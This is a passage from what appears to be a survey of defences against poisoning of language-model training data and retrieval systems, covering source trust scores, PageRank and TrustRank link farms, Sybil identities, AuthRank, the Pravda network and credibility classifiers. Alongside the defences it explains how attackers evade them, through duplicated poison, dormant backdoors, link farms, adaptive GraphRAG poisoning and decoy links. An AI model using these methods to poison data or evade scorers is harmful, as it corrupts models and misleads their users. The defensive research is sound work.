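Rose and colleagues designed this partly because unlearning one owner at a time fails when owners collude. They show that even exact unlearning can fail completely if the attacker duplicates the poison across two owners. Their method remained effective in tests of ten attacks on image, text and malware classifiers. It requires saving these gradients during training, though the researchers found ways to compress them.

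Operators of large models usually don't keep gradients, so *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) traces bad code completions using only the fine-tuning data and the completion a user reported. A language model writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour. A search tool then finds the training files with the most similar code, and a language model checks whether each file contains the same unsafe logic. In the main set-up, most attacks planted 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean files, a far more realistic share than 10%. Gao and colleagues report high accuracy and few false identifications, including against two attacks designed to evade the method.

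This method finds files that resemble the bad behaviour, which is weaker evidence than showing that they caused it. It will probably miss indirect poison like that made by Bouaziz and colleagues, where the target behaviour never appears in the training text. The method also relies on users reporting honestly. Rose and colleagues make the same assumption and warn that a malicious user could report false incidents to incriminate a data owner. If a scorer lowered a site's score after every traced incident, attackers could use false reports to get rivals removed.

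Tracing is easier when a model looks up documents as it answers. The system in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) repeats the search that led to a wrong answer and removes the texts responsible until the top results contain no more poison. The documents are outside the model, so deleting them removes the poison without retraining.

### Scoring sources by whether they agree

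A developer could score sources without waiting for an attack by comparing their claims, a method called truth discovery. The scorer first gives every source the same trust score and, for each question, picks the answer with the most support. It then raises the scores of sources that gave the winning answers, lowers the scores of the others, and recounts the votes using the new scores as weights. It repeats these steps until the scores settle.

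Dong and colleagues (2015) applied this idea to web pages in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. Software extracted factual statements from each page, and a statistical model estimated which were true. The model also estimated when the software had misread a page, so that a site would not lose trust for the software's mistake. The scores measure factual accuracy, and Dong and colleagues did not test them on poisoned training data.

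Agreement is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. One source's answer then has odds of 4 to 1 of being right. If three independent sources agree, the odds are 64 to 1, and if five agree, they are 1,024 to 1. But if an attacker publishes the same false claim on five sites, they amount to only one source. A scorer that treats them as independent will rate the false claim 16 times as likely as the true answer given by three honest sites. It will then lower the honest sites' trust scores for disagreeing, which makes the attacker's next false claim more likely to be accepted.

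Independent sites often agree on a true answer but rarely make the same unusual mistake, so shared errors suggest that one site copied another. An attacker who controls several sites can hide the copying by making them differ on everything except the target claim, and can earn trust by copying true facts from honest sites. Scraper sites copy without bad intent, so a developer can't treat all copying as hostile. A site that is first to publish something true will disagree with everyone else for a while and lose trust for it.

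Truth discovery is suited to detecting attacks on checkable facts, such as a drug's maximum dose, where many independent sources cover the same question. But much of the poison in experiments so far, such as gibberish after a trigger or praise for Boeing over Airbus, contains no clear fact to check.

### New sources and discarded names

Every score based on a track record has to give a starting value to sources that have none. The beta formula gives them 0.5. If the developer requires 0.9, a new source needs eight clean observations to qualify. But any source with a score below 0.5 can raise it to 0.5 by starting again under a new name. Jøsang and Ismail left this problem open and assumed that nobody can change identity.

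*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses a repeated game to study what happens when people can change their names freely. In each round, players meet at random and choose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who defected in the previous round, and this is enough to keep everyone cooperating as long as players usually stay for at least two rounds. If players can change names freely, a player can defect, take the 2 points and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts.

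One solution is for newcomers to accept bad treatment from established players until they have built a good record. Anyone who changes names must then go through this again, but honest newcomers are punished too. Friedman and Resnick considered an alternative in which everyone agrees to defect forever after a single defection. Newcomers could then be trusted from the start, but one mistake or one malicious player would end all cooperation. They prove that once mistakes or malice are possible, no stable arrangement in a large population achieves much more cooperation than distrusting all newcomers. Some unfairness to honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable while names are easy to change.

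Lowering the starting score involves the same trade-off. If the formula becomes (r + 1)/(r + s + 10), a new site starts at 0.1 and needs 80 clean observations to reach 0.9, so an attacker gains much less from a new name. But the hobbyist with the router guide, who has published 30 good pages in total, cannot score above 0.78. A corpus built using this formula would lose many small honest sites and keep the large ones.

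The dues may also be too small to deter an attacker. Newcomers in the game lose points to established players, whereas an attacker on the web only needs 80 harmless pages, which can be copied or generated by a language model, and can prepare many domains at once. Requiring a site to have existed for a year would take more time, but a patient attacker can prepare sites in parallel or buy old ones. Limiting how much data any one source can contribute would make each prepared site less useful to the attacker.

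Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee, which lets people trust newcomers at once but excludes honest ones who cannot afford it. Registering a domain already costs a small fee, evidently too small to stop anyone with a budget. They proposed certificates as well, which would give each person one permanent name within a community without revealing who they are. An authority would have to check that each person gets only one, and the open web has none. Scores based on links between sites are meant to limit fake identities without such an authority.

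### Why a dormant backdoor leaves a clean record

An attacker who plants a backdoor may never need to abandon a source's name. Suppose a site publishes 98 documents and 40 of them contain a well-written backdoor. Reviewers see nothing wrong, and the trained model passes every test. The scorer therefore counts all 98 documents as good, and the 40 poisoned ones help raise the site's score to 0.99. Shan and colleagues note that defences in general face this difficulty, because there is no misbehaviour to observe until an attacker uses the planted weakness.

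The record changes only when somebody uses the trigger, notices the result and traces it back to the documents. If the developer then reclassifies the 40 documents as bad, the site's score becomes 59/100, or 0.59. That correction requires a stored verdict for each document. Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting scheme can save space by keeping only two totals, but the developer then cannot tell how much each of the 40 false "good" verdicts still contributes. Even with full records, the scorer would go on accepting the site's documents, because 0.59 is above the 0.5 cut-off.

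## Scores from links and citations

A site's owner can keep its track record clean for as long as they like but normally can't make strangers link to it, so a scorer can treat each incoming link as a small vote of trust. Search engines have ranked pages this way since the late 1990s, and spammers have tried to manipulate the rankings for nearly as long. Most research on link scores therefore concerns web search or, more recently, systems that look up documents while answering a question. These studies measure which documents rank highest, without training a model on the documents a filter keeps.

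### PageRank

PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search engine, scores a page by the scores of the pages that link to it. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the formula as

r(p) = b · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − b)/n.

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and ω(q) is the number of links on page q, so each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The number of pages is n, and b is the damping factor, usually 0.85. The last term is a small score that every page gets, even if no other page links to it.

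A page's PageRank is the share of time that somebody browsing at random forever would spend on it. At each step, they follow a random link on the current page with probability 0.85, and otherwise jump to any page, chosen at random.

Take three pages, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The free score is 0.15/3 = 0.05, and the three scores must satisfy

A = 0.05 + 0.85·C

B = 0.05 + 0.425·A

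C = 0.05 + 0.425·A + 0.85·B.

The solution is A = 0.388, B = 0.215 and C = 0.397. A has only one incoming link but scores almost as high as C, which has two, because C has a high score and gives A its whole vote. For a large web, a computer starts with equal values and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

### What a link farm gains

The free score is the weak point. An attacker who creates k pages collects k free scores and can direct them all to one target page. Suppose each of the k pages links only to the target, the target links only to them, and nobody else links to any of them. If F is the score of each farm page and T is the target's score, then

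F = (1 − b)/n + b·T/k

T = (1 − b)/n + b·k·F.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

T = (1 + bk) / ((1 + b)n).

The average page scores 1/n. With b = 0.85 and k = 100, the target scores about 46 times as much, even with no links from honest sites. Each additional farm page adds a little under half an average page's score, so the gain keeps growing as long as the attacker can afford new pages.

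Part of this gain comes from the target's links back to the farm. If the target linked only to outside pages that never led back to it, its score would be about 13 times the average. Linking back keeps the score circulating inside the farm and multiplies it by 1/(1 − b²), which is 3.6. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) note in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* that a page can often raise its PageRank this way by a factor of three to four with a single partner.

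Spam sites were already getting high PageRank scores in 2003. Gyöngyi and colleagues took the 31 million sites indexed by the AltaVista search engine that August, sorted them by PageRank from highest to lowest, and split them into 20 groups that each held 5% of the total score. They checked a sample from each group by hand. In the second group, which contained only 665 sites, almost 20% of the usable sample was spam. In the ninth and tenth groups, half of the usable sample was spam.

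### Starting from sites that people have checked

Gyöngyi and colleagues' remedy, TrustRank, takes away the free score. A person checks a small group of sites, the trusted seed set, and only those sites start with any trust. The formula becomes

r(p) = b · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − b) · d(p),

where d(p) is 1/m for each of the m seeds and 0 for every other page. For the link farm, the two equations shrink to F = b·T/k and T = b·k·F, so T = b²·T. The only solution is T = 0, whether the farm has a hundred pages or a million.

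TrustRank relies on the assumption that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues chose their seeds by running PageRank with every link reversed, which finds sites from which trust can spread widely. Many of the top-ranked sites were spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory with all its links. The researchers kept only sites listed in a major directory, examined 1,250 of them, and accepted 178. An identifiable organisation, such as a university, company or government body, controlled the content of each accepted site.

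With these 178 seeds, the top five of 20 TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam, but spam made up 31% of the usable sample in the eleventh group. The first author judged both the seeds and the test sample, which could have biased the result. "Spam" here meant an attempt to mislead a search engine, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether TrustRank can detect well-written poison on a site with ordinary links.

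TrustRank also gives many honest sites a score of zero. About 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so all of them except any seeds scored zero. Gyöngyi and colleagues did not see this as a problem because a search engine would rank such sites low anyway. But a developer who filters training data by TrustRank would exclude them entirely, including the hobbyist's router guide if nobody had linked to it.

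A single link from a trusted site can undo much of the protection. If trust x reaches the farm's target through one outside link, the target's score is T = x + b²·T, which gives T = 3.6x. One partner page is enough for the full effect, so the number of farm pages no longer matters. Suppose a web of a million pages has 200 seeds, and one seed has 50 outgoing links and no incoming ones. If one of those links leads to the attacker's target, the target scores about 46 times the average, roughly what the hundred-page farm achieved under PageRank.

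Attackers can get links from reputable sites in several ways. Gyöngyi and colleagues mention spammers who post addresses on unmoderated message boards or set up "honey pots", sites that offer something useful so that honest people link to them. An attacker can also buy an expired domain that reputable sites still link to. In Gyöngyi and colleagues' example of seven pages, one link from a good page gave a bad page a score of 0.13, while one good page scored 0.12 and another, which had no incoming links, scored 0.

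### Which scores can resist Sybil identities

A link farm is a set of Sybil identities. As Traupman explains, Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that every symmetric scoring system is in theory vulnerable to such identities. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of links, so relabelling the sites would not change the scores.

An attacker could copy the entire web, link for link, using fake sites. One of the fakes would then have the same position in the copy as the most trusted site has in the original. A symmetric scorer must give both the same score, because it scores sites only by their position in the network. PageRank is symmetric, so this attack works against it whatever the damping factor.

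A scorer can avoid this result only by treating some named site differently from the rest, as TrustRank does with its seeds. Cheng and Friedman showed that some asymmetric functions resist Sybil identities. Traupman mentions a scheme based on maximum flow, which treats links as pipes of limited width and scores a site by how much trust can flow to it from a chosen starting point. If the only pipe to the attacker's sites is narrow, adding more sites behind it does not let more trust through.

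A score must be asymmetric to resist manipulation, but asymmetry is not enough. TrustRank is asymmetric, yet in the calculation above, a site with one trusted link can multiply its score by 3.6 by adding a single fake partner.

Cheng and Friedman's standard is also strict, because a system fails if any site can improve its rank by using Sybil identities. Hopcroft and Sheldon aim only to limit the gain. They score a page by the chance that a random browser reaches it before the first jump. The page's own links cannot affect this chance, so linking back to the farm pages doesn't help and the factor of 3.6 disappears. But if browsing can start on any page, a hundred farm pages still raise the target's score from 1/n to (1 + 100b)/n, which is 86 times the original score. If browsing starts only from trusted sites, the fake pages add nothing.

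Later work has changed the requirements and the setting. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stronger conditions for networks such as file sharing, where participants do work for one another. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) treats link spam as a game between rankers and spammers, and judges a ranking by its distortion as well as its resistance to spam. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) offers a strong correctness guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions. Its intended uses include online marketplaces and review sites. Such guarantees are hard to carry over to training data because developers rarely get the kind of feedback that a cheated buyer can give.

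### AuthRank: links inferred from the text

Many document collections contain few links. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) addresses this problem in cyber threat intelligence, the reports and feeds that security teams use to track hacking groups and malicious websites. Explicit citations are rare in these sources, and a report may cite an older one only to refute it, so *AuthRank* uses a language model to infer the links.

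The procedure has five steps:

1. Find pairs of documents whose texts are broadly similar, and have a language model rate from 0 to 1 how far the later one continues the discussion in the earlier one.
2. Add a link from the later document to the earlier one, weighted by this rating, and compute PageRank.
3. Reduce the scores of old documents. Once a document passes a chosen age, it loses 1% of its score for each further month.
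4. Add the average score of the author's earlier documents, so that a new report by an established author does not start from nothing.
5. When somebody asks a question, retrieve the 2k most similar passages, re-rank them by score, and give the top k to the model that writes the answer, with their scores attached.

Jia and colleagues re-rank in two passes because a single weighted sum of similarity and score would let reputable but irrelevant documents outrank relevant ones.

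The first test used MS MARCO, a standard set of questions and web passages, with one to five poisoned documents per question. AuthRank raised accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The dataset has no dates or author names, so the test used a reduced version of the system, without time decay, author scores, or the dates that normally help decide which way an inferred link points.

The second test used about 300 excerpts from sources such as security companies' blogs, Reuters and Wikipedia. For each of five questions about hacking groups, Jia and colleagues added ten poisoned passages that supported a false answer. The table gives the highest AuthRank score among the genuine and the poisoned passages retrieved.

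| Question | Planted answer | Best genuine | Best poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Cozy Bear affiliated with? | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct (Russia) |
| What kind of organisation is Fancy Bear? | Independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct (state-sponsored) |
| Whom does Lazarus Group attack? | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct (finance and cryptocurrency) |
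| What is Scattered Spider's purpose? | Testing companies' security | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| What does "Scattered Spider" mean? | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct (a criminal group) |

In the fourth case, the system retrieved only poisoned documents, and the model declined to answer because no source had a high score. This is a good outcome for a system that can decline. However, the cases cover only five questions, all about well-known groups that other documents had already discussed at length, and Jia and colleagues call the cases illustrative.

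Jia and colleagues also tested a single fake blog post that declared a new web domain harmless, as an attacker might do before using the domain. The model repeated the claim without AuthRank, but with AuthRank the post scored 0.05 and the model answered that it did not know. AuthRank gives a low score to any new report whose author is not already represented in the collection, so an honest researcher who was first to report on the domain might have been treated the same way. In threat intelligence, the first report is often the most valuable. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not measure how often the system wrongly suppresses truthful reports.

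The attacker in these tests also knew nothing about the scores. An adaptive attacker could publish under a respected author's name or write documents that appear to continue one another. The language model would then infer the links, so the attacker would not need to create any. Inferred links run only from later documents to earlier ones, so they cannot form loops, and the factor of 3.6 does not apply. But if a hundred later documents each had a single inferred link, all to the same planted report, that report would still have 86 times the PageRank of one with no incoming links. The order of publication offers little protection, since a publisher can put any date on a page.

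*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this kind of adaptation working against a related system, which turns its documents into a network of facts and searches it to answer questions. Ordinary poisoning was less effective against this system than against plain retrieval. On cybersecurity questions, its success rate fell from 97.4% to 68.4%, partly because the system favored well-connected facts and the planted ones had few connections. Liang and colleagues then planted supporting facts around each false one, and their attack succeeded up to 98% of the time. The system they attacked did not use AuthRank, but Jia and colleagues cite the attack as a threat to their own network of links.

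AuthRank would need further changes before it could filter training data. Its last step compares documents that answer the same question, but a training filter has no question and must apply one cut-off to the whole corpus. Building the links took a few hours for a small collection. A pretraining corpus has billions of documents, and asking a language model about every similar pair would take far too much computation.

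### Links that take trust away

AuthRank's links can only add to a score. ClaimTrust, an earlier system, also uses negative links between documents that contradict each other. Qian, Li and Wang (2025), in *ClaimTrust*, had a language model extract factual claims from 814 political news articles and decide which claims supported or contradicted one another. Most documents start with a score of 0.5, and the system repeatedly updates each score as

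s = 0.15 · s₀ + 0.85 · (1 + P − N)/2,

where s₀ is the starting score, P is the average score of the documents that support this one, and N is the average score of those that contradict it. Either average is 0 if there are no such documents.

Suppose an honest article has ten supporters that each score 0.8 and nothing contradicts it, so its score is 0.84. An attacker then publishes one article that contradicts it and another that supports the contradicting article. If links count in both directions and the ten supporters stay at 0.8, the honest article's score falls to 0.60. The contradicting article settles at 0.56 and the attacker's other article at 0.74, which is higher than the honest article's score. One contradiction carries as much weight as many because P and N are separate averages.

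Jia and colleagues avoided negative links because attackers could use them to downgrade legitimate documents. They also object that ClaimTrust allows several links between the same two documents, so a false claim can gain authority by appearing among many true ones. Qian and colleagues did not test ClaimTrust against an attacker. In their retrieval test of 200 questions, a language model rated the answers about 11% better with ClaimTrust. However, only 1.5% of answers contained the expected text, with or without ClaimTrust, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy.

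Contradiction is still useful evidence if something outside the network shows which side is wrong. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, get this from human feedback. Their system looks for scores between 0 and 1 that make three kinds of error small:

- (τᵢ − τⱼ)² for documents that support each other or share a source;
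- (τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² for documents that contradict each other;
- (τᵢ − yᵢ)² for documents that people have marked as reliable (y near 1) or unreliable (y near 0).

The second term only requires the two scores to add up to 1, so it cannot be used alone to identify the false document. The feedback provides that information, much as seeds do in TrustRank, and its effect weakens with each additional link.

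Li and Chen tested the system on three collections of 805 to 1,037 documents. They planted invented contradictions for half the questions and simulated feedback on 30% of the documents. The share of factual documents among the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%. In a comparison on two of the collections, the share was 51% with ordinary retrieval, 62% when the system used the feedback without spreading it, and 92% with the full method.

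Those two collections do not record sources, so Li and Chen assigned the documents to simulated ones. They never put a factual and a planted document in the same source, which made the task easier. Without the same-source links, the share fell from 92% to 79%. An attacker who launders text by writing it into a reputable site would make those links mislead the system.

The system still helped when 40% of the feedback was wrong, but those errors were random, whereas a malicious user would choose which documents to mark. The system also used far more feedback than a web corpus could have. Gyöngyi and colleagues' 178 seeds made up less than 0.001% of their sites.

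### The Pravda network

The Pravda network shows why repetition is poor evidence. Its roughly 150 websites, in dozens of languages, republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media accounts. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites have few human readers, the group suggested that one purpose might be to influence language models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

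NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested the idea in March 2025. It asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the claims about 33% of the time. Some questions were neutral, while others assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. In their test of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They argue that such answers appear mostly on topics that reliable outlets have hardly covered, so a search finds few other sources. The two studies used different questions, so their results are not directly comparable, but the second makes it doubtful that the network has broadly changed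 chatbots' answers.

Neither test shows that Pravda articles changed a model through training. Several chatbots in NewsGuard's test cited specific Pravda pages, which suggests they found them through live web search. To isolate the effect of training, a researcher would have to switch search off and, ideally, compare the model with one trained on the same corpus without the network's pages. Only a developer can make that comparison for a commercial model. Graf and colleagues showed that planted texts can shift small models during pretraining, but they inserted the texts themselves and did not study the Pravda network.

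This distinction affects which defence to choose. If gaps in coverage cause most of the problem, a low source score helps a search-based chatbot only if the chatbot can report that it found nothing reliable, as AuthRank did with the new domain. Removing the pages from a training corpus would not stop a chatbot from finding them through search.

A scorer that counts agreement or infers links from similar text could treat 150 sites repeating one another as 150 independent sources. TrustRank would give these sites no trust unless a trusted site linked to them, but some reputable sites do link to them. In March 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst reported nearly 2,000 links to the network on Wikipedia. Wikipedia tags its external links as ones search engines should ignore. A scorer that respects the tag would pass no trust through them,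 but one that ignores it and uses Wikipedia as a seed would give the network a share of Wikipedia's trust.

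## Supervised credibility classifiers and how sources evade them

Scores based on track records or links each use one kind of evidence and a formula chosen by a person. A supervised scorer can combine many kinds of evidence, and it learns from labelled sources how much weight to give each.

### Building a scorer from labelled sources

Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect labelled sources, such as domains that journalists have rated for reliability.
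2. Describe each source by a list of numbers called features. These might include the domain's age, its popularity rank, the share of its links that go to badly rated sites, and whether a security company has flagged it. A language model can also turn the site's text into numbers.
3. Set some sources aside and train a model on the rest, adjusting it until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible.
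4. Check the model on the sources set aside, then use it to score sources that nobody has labelled.

A supervised credibility classifier can rate a new site before it has a track record. But it measures only how closely a site resembles reliable ones, so a hostile site that matches a reliable one in every feature will get the same score.

Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018), in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, built an early credibility classifier to keep false reports out of AI systems that collect news of security threats. An attacker might invent a flaw in Firefox to waste defenders' time, or deny that a real flaw exists so that defenders leave it unfixed. The researchers collected 14,500 posts from Reddit's security forums, and graduate students labelled a sample of 2,000. After the researchers discarded posts on which the students disagreed too much,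 953 credible and 253 non-credible posts remained.

One part of the scorer looks at a post's security vocabulary. It turns each term into a list of numbers, adds the lists together, and measures how far the result lies from the centre of the credible posts (d_c) and from the centre of the non-credible ones (d_n). The post's score is

1 − d_c / (d_c + d_n).

A post reporting a working attack on an add-on for the Joomla website software had distances d_c = 0.00697 and d_n = 0.02646, so it scored 0.79. A sarcastic post about a botched repair to the cryptocurrency Verge had d_c = 0.02986 and d_n = 0.00343, so it scored 0.10.

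The other part is a support vector machine that uses features such as the post's length and votes, the reputation of any site it links to, and the posting account's age and karma (points earned from other users). On a roughly balanced set of posts, the vocabulary model was right 66.9% of the time, the support vector machine 58.0%, and the two together 71.5%. The combined model misclassified 26% of one class and 31% of the other.

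Khurana and colleagues scored posts rather than accounts. They found that two of the strongest signs of a credible post were its length and a link to an established news site. An attacker can lengthen a false report and add such a link in seconds. They did not test the scorer against an attacker or train a model on the posts it accepted.

### A score with visible arithmetic

*CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) uses weights chosen by hand, so anyone can check how each signal affects the result, whereas the weights inside a trained model can be hard to interpret. Its dataset merges two public lists of unreliable news sites, OpenSources and Iffy.news, and covers 2,672 domains.

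A domain's category on those lists has a weight of 0.50. Category scores are 0 for "fake", 0.5 for "mixed" and 1 for "reliable". A separate rating from Iffy.news and the number of fact-checked claims each have a weight of 0.15, and popularity and age each have a weight of 0.05. Popularity is 1 − log₁₀(rank)/6, so the web's top site gets 1 and the millionth gets 0. Age is the number of years divided by 20, capped at 1. If a signal is missing, its weight is added to the category's.

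Take a "mixed" site with an Iffy.news rating of 0.4. It is 14 years old, ranks 10,000th in popularity, and has no fact-checked claims on record.

| Signal | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Iffy.news rating | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| Popularity | 1 − 4/6 = 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Age | 14/20 = 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Fact-checks (missing, so category) | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
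| Remaining weight (category) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| **Score** | | | **0.487** |

The last row fills a gap in the published formula, whose weights add up to only 0.90. The highest score in the dataset is 0.962, which is impossible with a total weight of 0.90, so the remaining 0.10 presumably goes to the category as well.

Even if the owner made this site the most popular on the web and waited until it was 20 years old, its score would rise only to 0.535. The score is hard to manipulate because it mostly repeats the information in the two lists. For the same reason, it provides no information about a new site. Loth and colleagues tell users to treat any domain missing from the dataset as unknown.

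The other signals were also weak indicators of misinformation. The median domain was 14 years old, and Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns of malware and phishing, flagged only two of the 2,672. Signals that help detect phishing sites, which often last only days or weeks, can therefore miss established sites that publish falsehoods.

### Scoring tens of millions of domains

A scorer for pretraining data has to rate sites that no existing list rates. Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *CrediBench* using Common Crawl, a public web archive that many language model developers also use. They released eight monthly snapshots and studied the three from October to December 2024, each with 45 to 51 million domains and at least a billion links between them.

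The first test used 11,520 news domains, each with a score between 0 and 1 that combines ratings from six expert sources. The training set contained 60% of these domains, the tuning set 20%, and the test set the remaining 20%.

For the text, they kept six documents of varying length from each domain. A language model converted them into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A small neural network then learned to predict the expert score from the embedding.

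A graph neural network processed the links. Each domain starts with a list of random numbers. In each round, the network computes a new list for every domain from its current list and those of its neighbours, and training determines how much weight each neighbour gets. After three rounds, a domain's list reflects sites up to three links away. To limit computation, the network samples at most 30 neighbours at each step, so up to 27,930 sites can influence one score. With this limit, going from one round to three reduced the average error from 0.138 to 0.129, so a site's wider neighbourhood carries information. PageRank also passes scores along links, but it uses a fixed formula instead of one learned from labels.

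The combined model joins the text and link lists end to end and gives them to another small network. The best version also averages each list over three months. These are the results for December, where the error is the gap between the predicted score and the experts' score:

| Method | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every domain | 0.167 | 0.546 |
| GPT-5-mini, given the domain name | 0.162 | 0.765 |
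| GPT-5-mini with web search | 0.158 | 0.719 |
| Links only | 0.128 | 0.763 |
| Text only | 0.118 | 0.506 |
| Text and links | 0.111 | 0.611 |
| Text and links over three months | 0.107 | 0.515 |

The best model's average error was 36% lower than that of a constant guess, but its worst error, 0.515, was hardly lower than the constant guess's worst error. An error that large could give a site that experts score at 0.2 a score above 0.7. Large errors matter more for security than for ordinary prediction because an attacker can look for the sites that the scorer gets badly wrong.

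Asking a language model to rate a domain by name worked poorly. Without web search, GPT-5-mini gave no rating for 19% of the domains in one set of queries, almost always because it had too little information about them. A newly registered hostile site would probably also go unrated.

The second test classified domains only as credible or not, using a much larger set of labels taken mainly from lists of phishing and legitimate addresses. The best model, again using text and links over three months, was right 85% of the time. In the December snapshot, the best text-only model reached 72.8% and the best links-only model 68.9%, compared with 53% for giving every domain the same label. Combining text and links for a single month raised accuracy to 83.6%, so the two evidently provide different information.

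This kind of scoring requires a manageable amount of compute. Building one month's graph took about 120 hours on a 16-core machine, and the scorer, unlike the leave-one-out test, doesn't need a separate training run for each site.

### The sites missing from the graph

Before training, Kondrup and colleagues removed domains with fewer than three links. They reasoned that such sites rarely matter in searches, and removing them makes the graph easier to handle. That makes sense for a search tool, but a crawler gathering training data may collect a page that no searcher would see.

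A new hostile site is likely to have few links, so it may be missing from the graph. If developers accept unscored sites, an attacker can avoid the scorer by keeping the site obscure. Rejecting all unscored sites would also exclude small honest ones, as with TrustRank.

A site's owner can also easily get three links by linking to three other sites, if outgoing links count towards the total, as they normally do in a graph of this kind. The site then enters the graph with very little link evidence about it. Kondrup and colleagues suspect that such sparsely linked domains cause the links-only model's largest errors.

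### Does the scorer still work a month later?

The web changes quickly. Only 19% of the links in the three snapshots appeared in all of them. Kondrup and colleagues therefore trained models on one month and tested them on the next. The table shows the models' accuracy on the credible-or-not test, in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Links only | Text only | Text and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
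| October | October | 73.0 | 71.9 | 81.4 |
| October | November | 47.5 | 73.3 | 81.2 |
| November | November | 74.3 | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| November | December | 54.0 | 71.6 | 79.2 |

After one month, the links-only model did no better than chance. Kondrup and colleagues attribute this to changes in the links. The random starting numbers may also have contributed, if the model had learned to identify particular domains by them. The model that combined text and links still performed well. In this test, it was a graph neural network that started from text embeddings instead of random numbers, which gave it a stable input.

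The absolute figures are somewhat uncertain because the main results give the same combined model 75.7% for October instead of 81.4%. This discrepancy is too small to explain the contrast with the links-only model. But one month is a short test, and about 80% of October's domains were still present in November. The changes were also not made in response to the scorer, as an adaptive attacker's would be.

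### Why an earlier study reported 95%

Waissbluth and Farid (2022), in *Domain-Level Detection and Disruption of Disinformation*, reported much higher accuracy from much simpler features. They studied 2,435 domains from lists of disinformation sites kept by NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, and 5,396 popular domains that were not on those lists.

Their link model used just three numbers for each domain: the share of incoming links that came from disinformation sites, the share of outgoing links that went to them, and the ratio of incoming to outgoing links. It was right 95.1% of the time. A model that also used the site's text and its meta tags (the descriptions a site provides for search engines) reached 96.3%.

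The comparison was easier than CrediBench's because popular sites such as shops and banks differ from political disinformation sites in many ways unrelated to reliability. Waissbluth and Farid call this comparison group relatively crude. A classifier that labeled every domain reliable would have been right 69% of the time.

Many of the disinformation sites were also near copies of one another. A single company, Metric Media, controlled 36% of them, mostly sites made to look like local newspapers, with similar layouts and stories. A random split puts some of these in the training set and others in the test set, so the model can recognise a test site by its resemblance to sites it was trained on. When the researchers kept only one domain from each such network, recall for disinformation sites dropped from 93.7% to 74.4%. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 94.3%, because 84% of the remaining domains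 were reliable. Waissbluth and Farid attribute the lower recall to the smaller, more varied dataset and expect more data to help.

They also tried the full model on 61 new domains shared by one Telegram channel. It flagged 21 that they confirmed as disinformation sites, plus one ordinary site by mistake. They did not say how many disinformation sites it missed.

This study and *CrediBench* both predicted labels that people had given to websites. Neither tested whether a scorer can find poisoned training data, and neither trained a language model on the sites its scorer accepted.

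### What a site's owner can change

Anyone can use these scorers to sort sites whose owners don't know about the scoring. An adaptive attacker will try to change the features the scorers use, and some are much easier to change than others.

| Feature | Can the owner change it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and style | Yes | Attempts needed to find wording that passes |
| Outgoing links | Yes | Almost nothing |
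| Domain name and server addresses | Yes | A registration fee or a few extra servers |
| Domain age | Only by waiting or buying | Time, or the price of an old domain |
| Incoming links | Only those from sites the owner controls | Useful content, paid links or an expired domain |
| Popularity | Partly | Real readers or convincing fake traffic |
| Expert ratings and security lists | Not directly | Staying unnoticed or influencing the raters |

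A site owner can easily lower the outgoing share in Waissbluth and Farid's model by adding links to reputable sites. If a site links to ten others and six of them are on disinformation lists, its outgoing share is 0.6. Adding links to 50 reputable sites lowers the share to 0.1 without removing any of the original links. Waissbluth and Farid expect disinformation sites to try decoys like these and say that developers would then need ways to detect them.

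The incoming share is harder to influence, because the model counts incoming links only from domains that already have labels, and an attacker's new domains have none. But the attacker doesn't need to influence it for a new site that no disinformation site links to.

### Rewording a text until it passes

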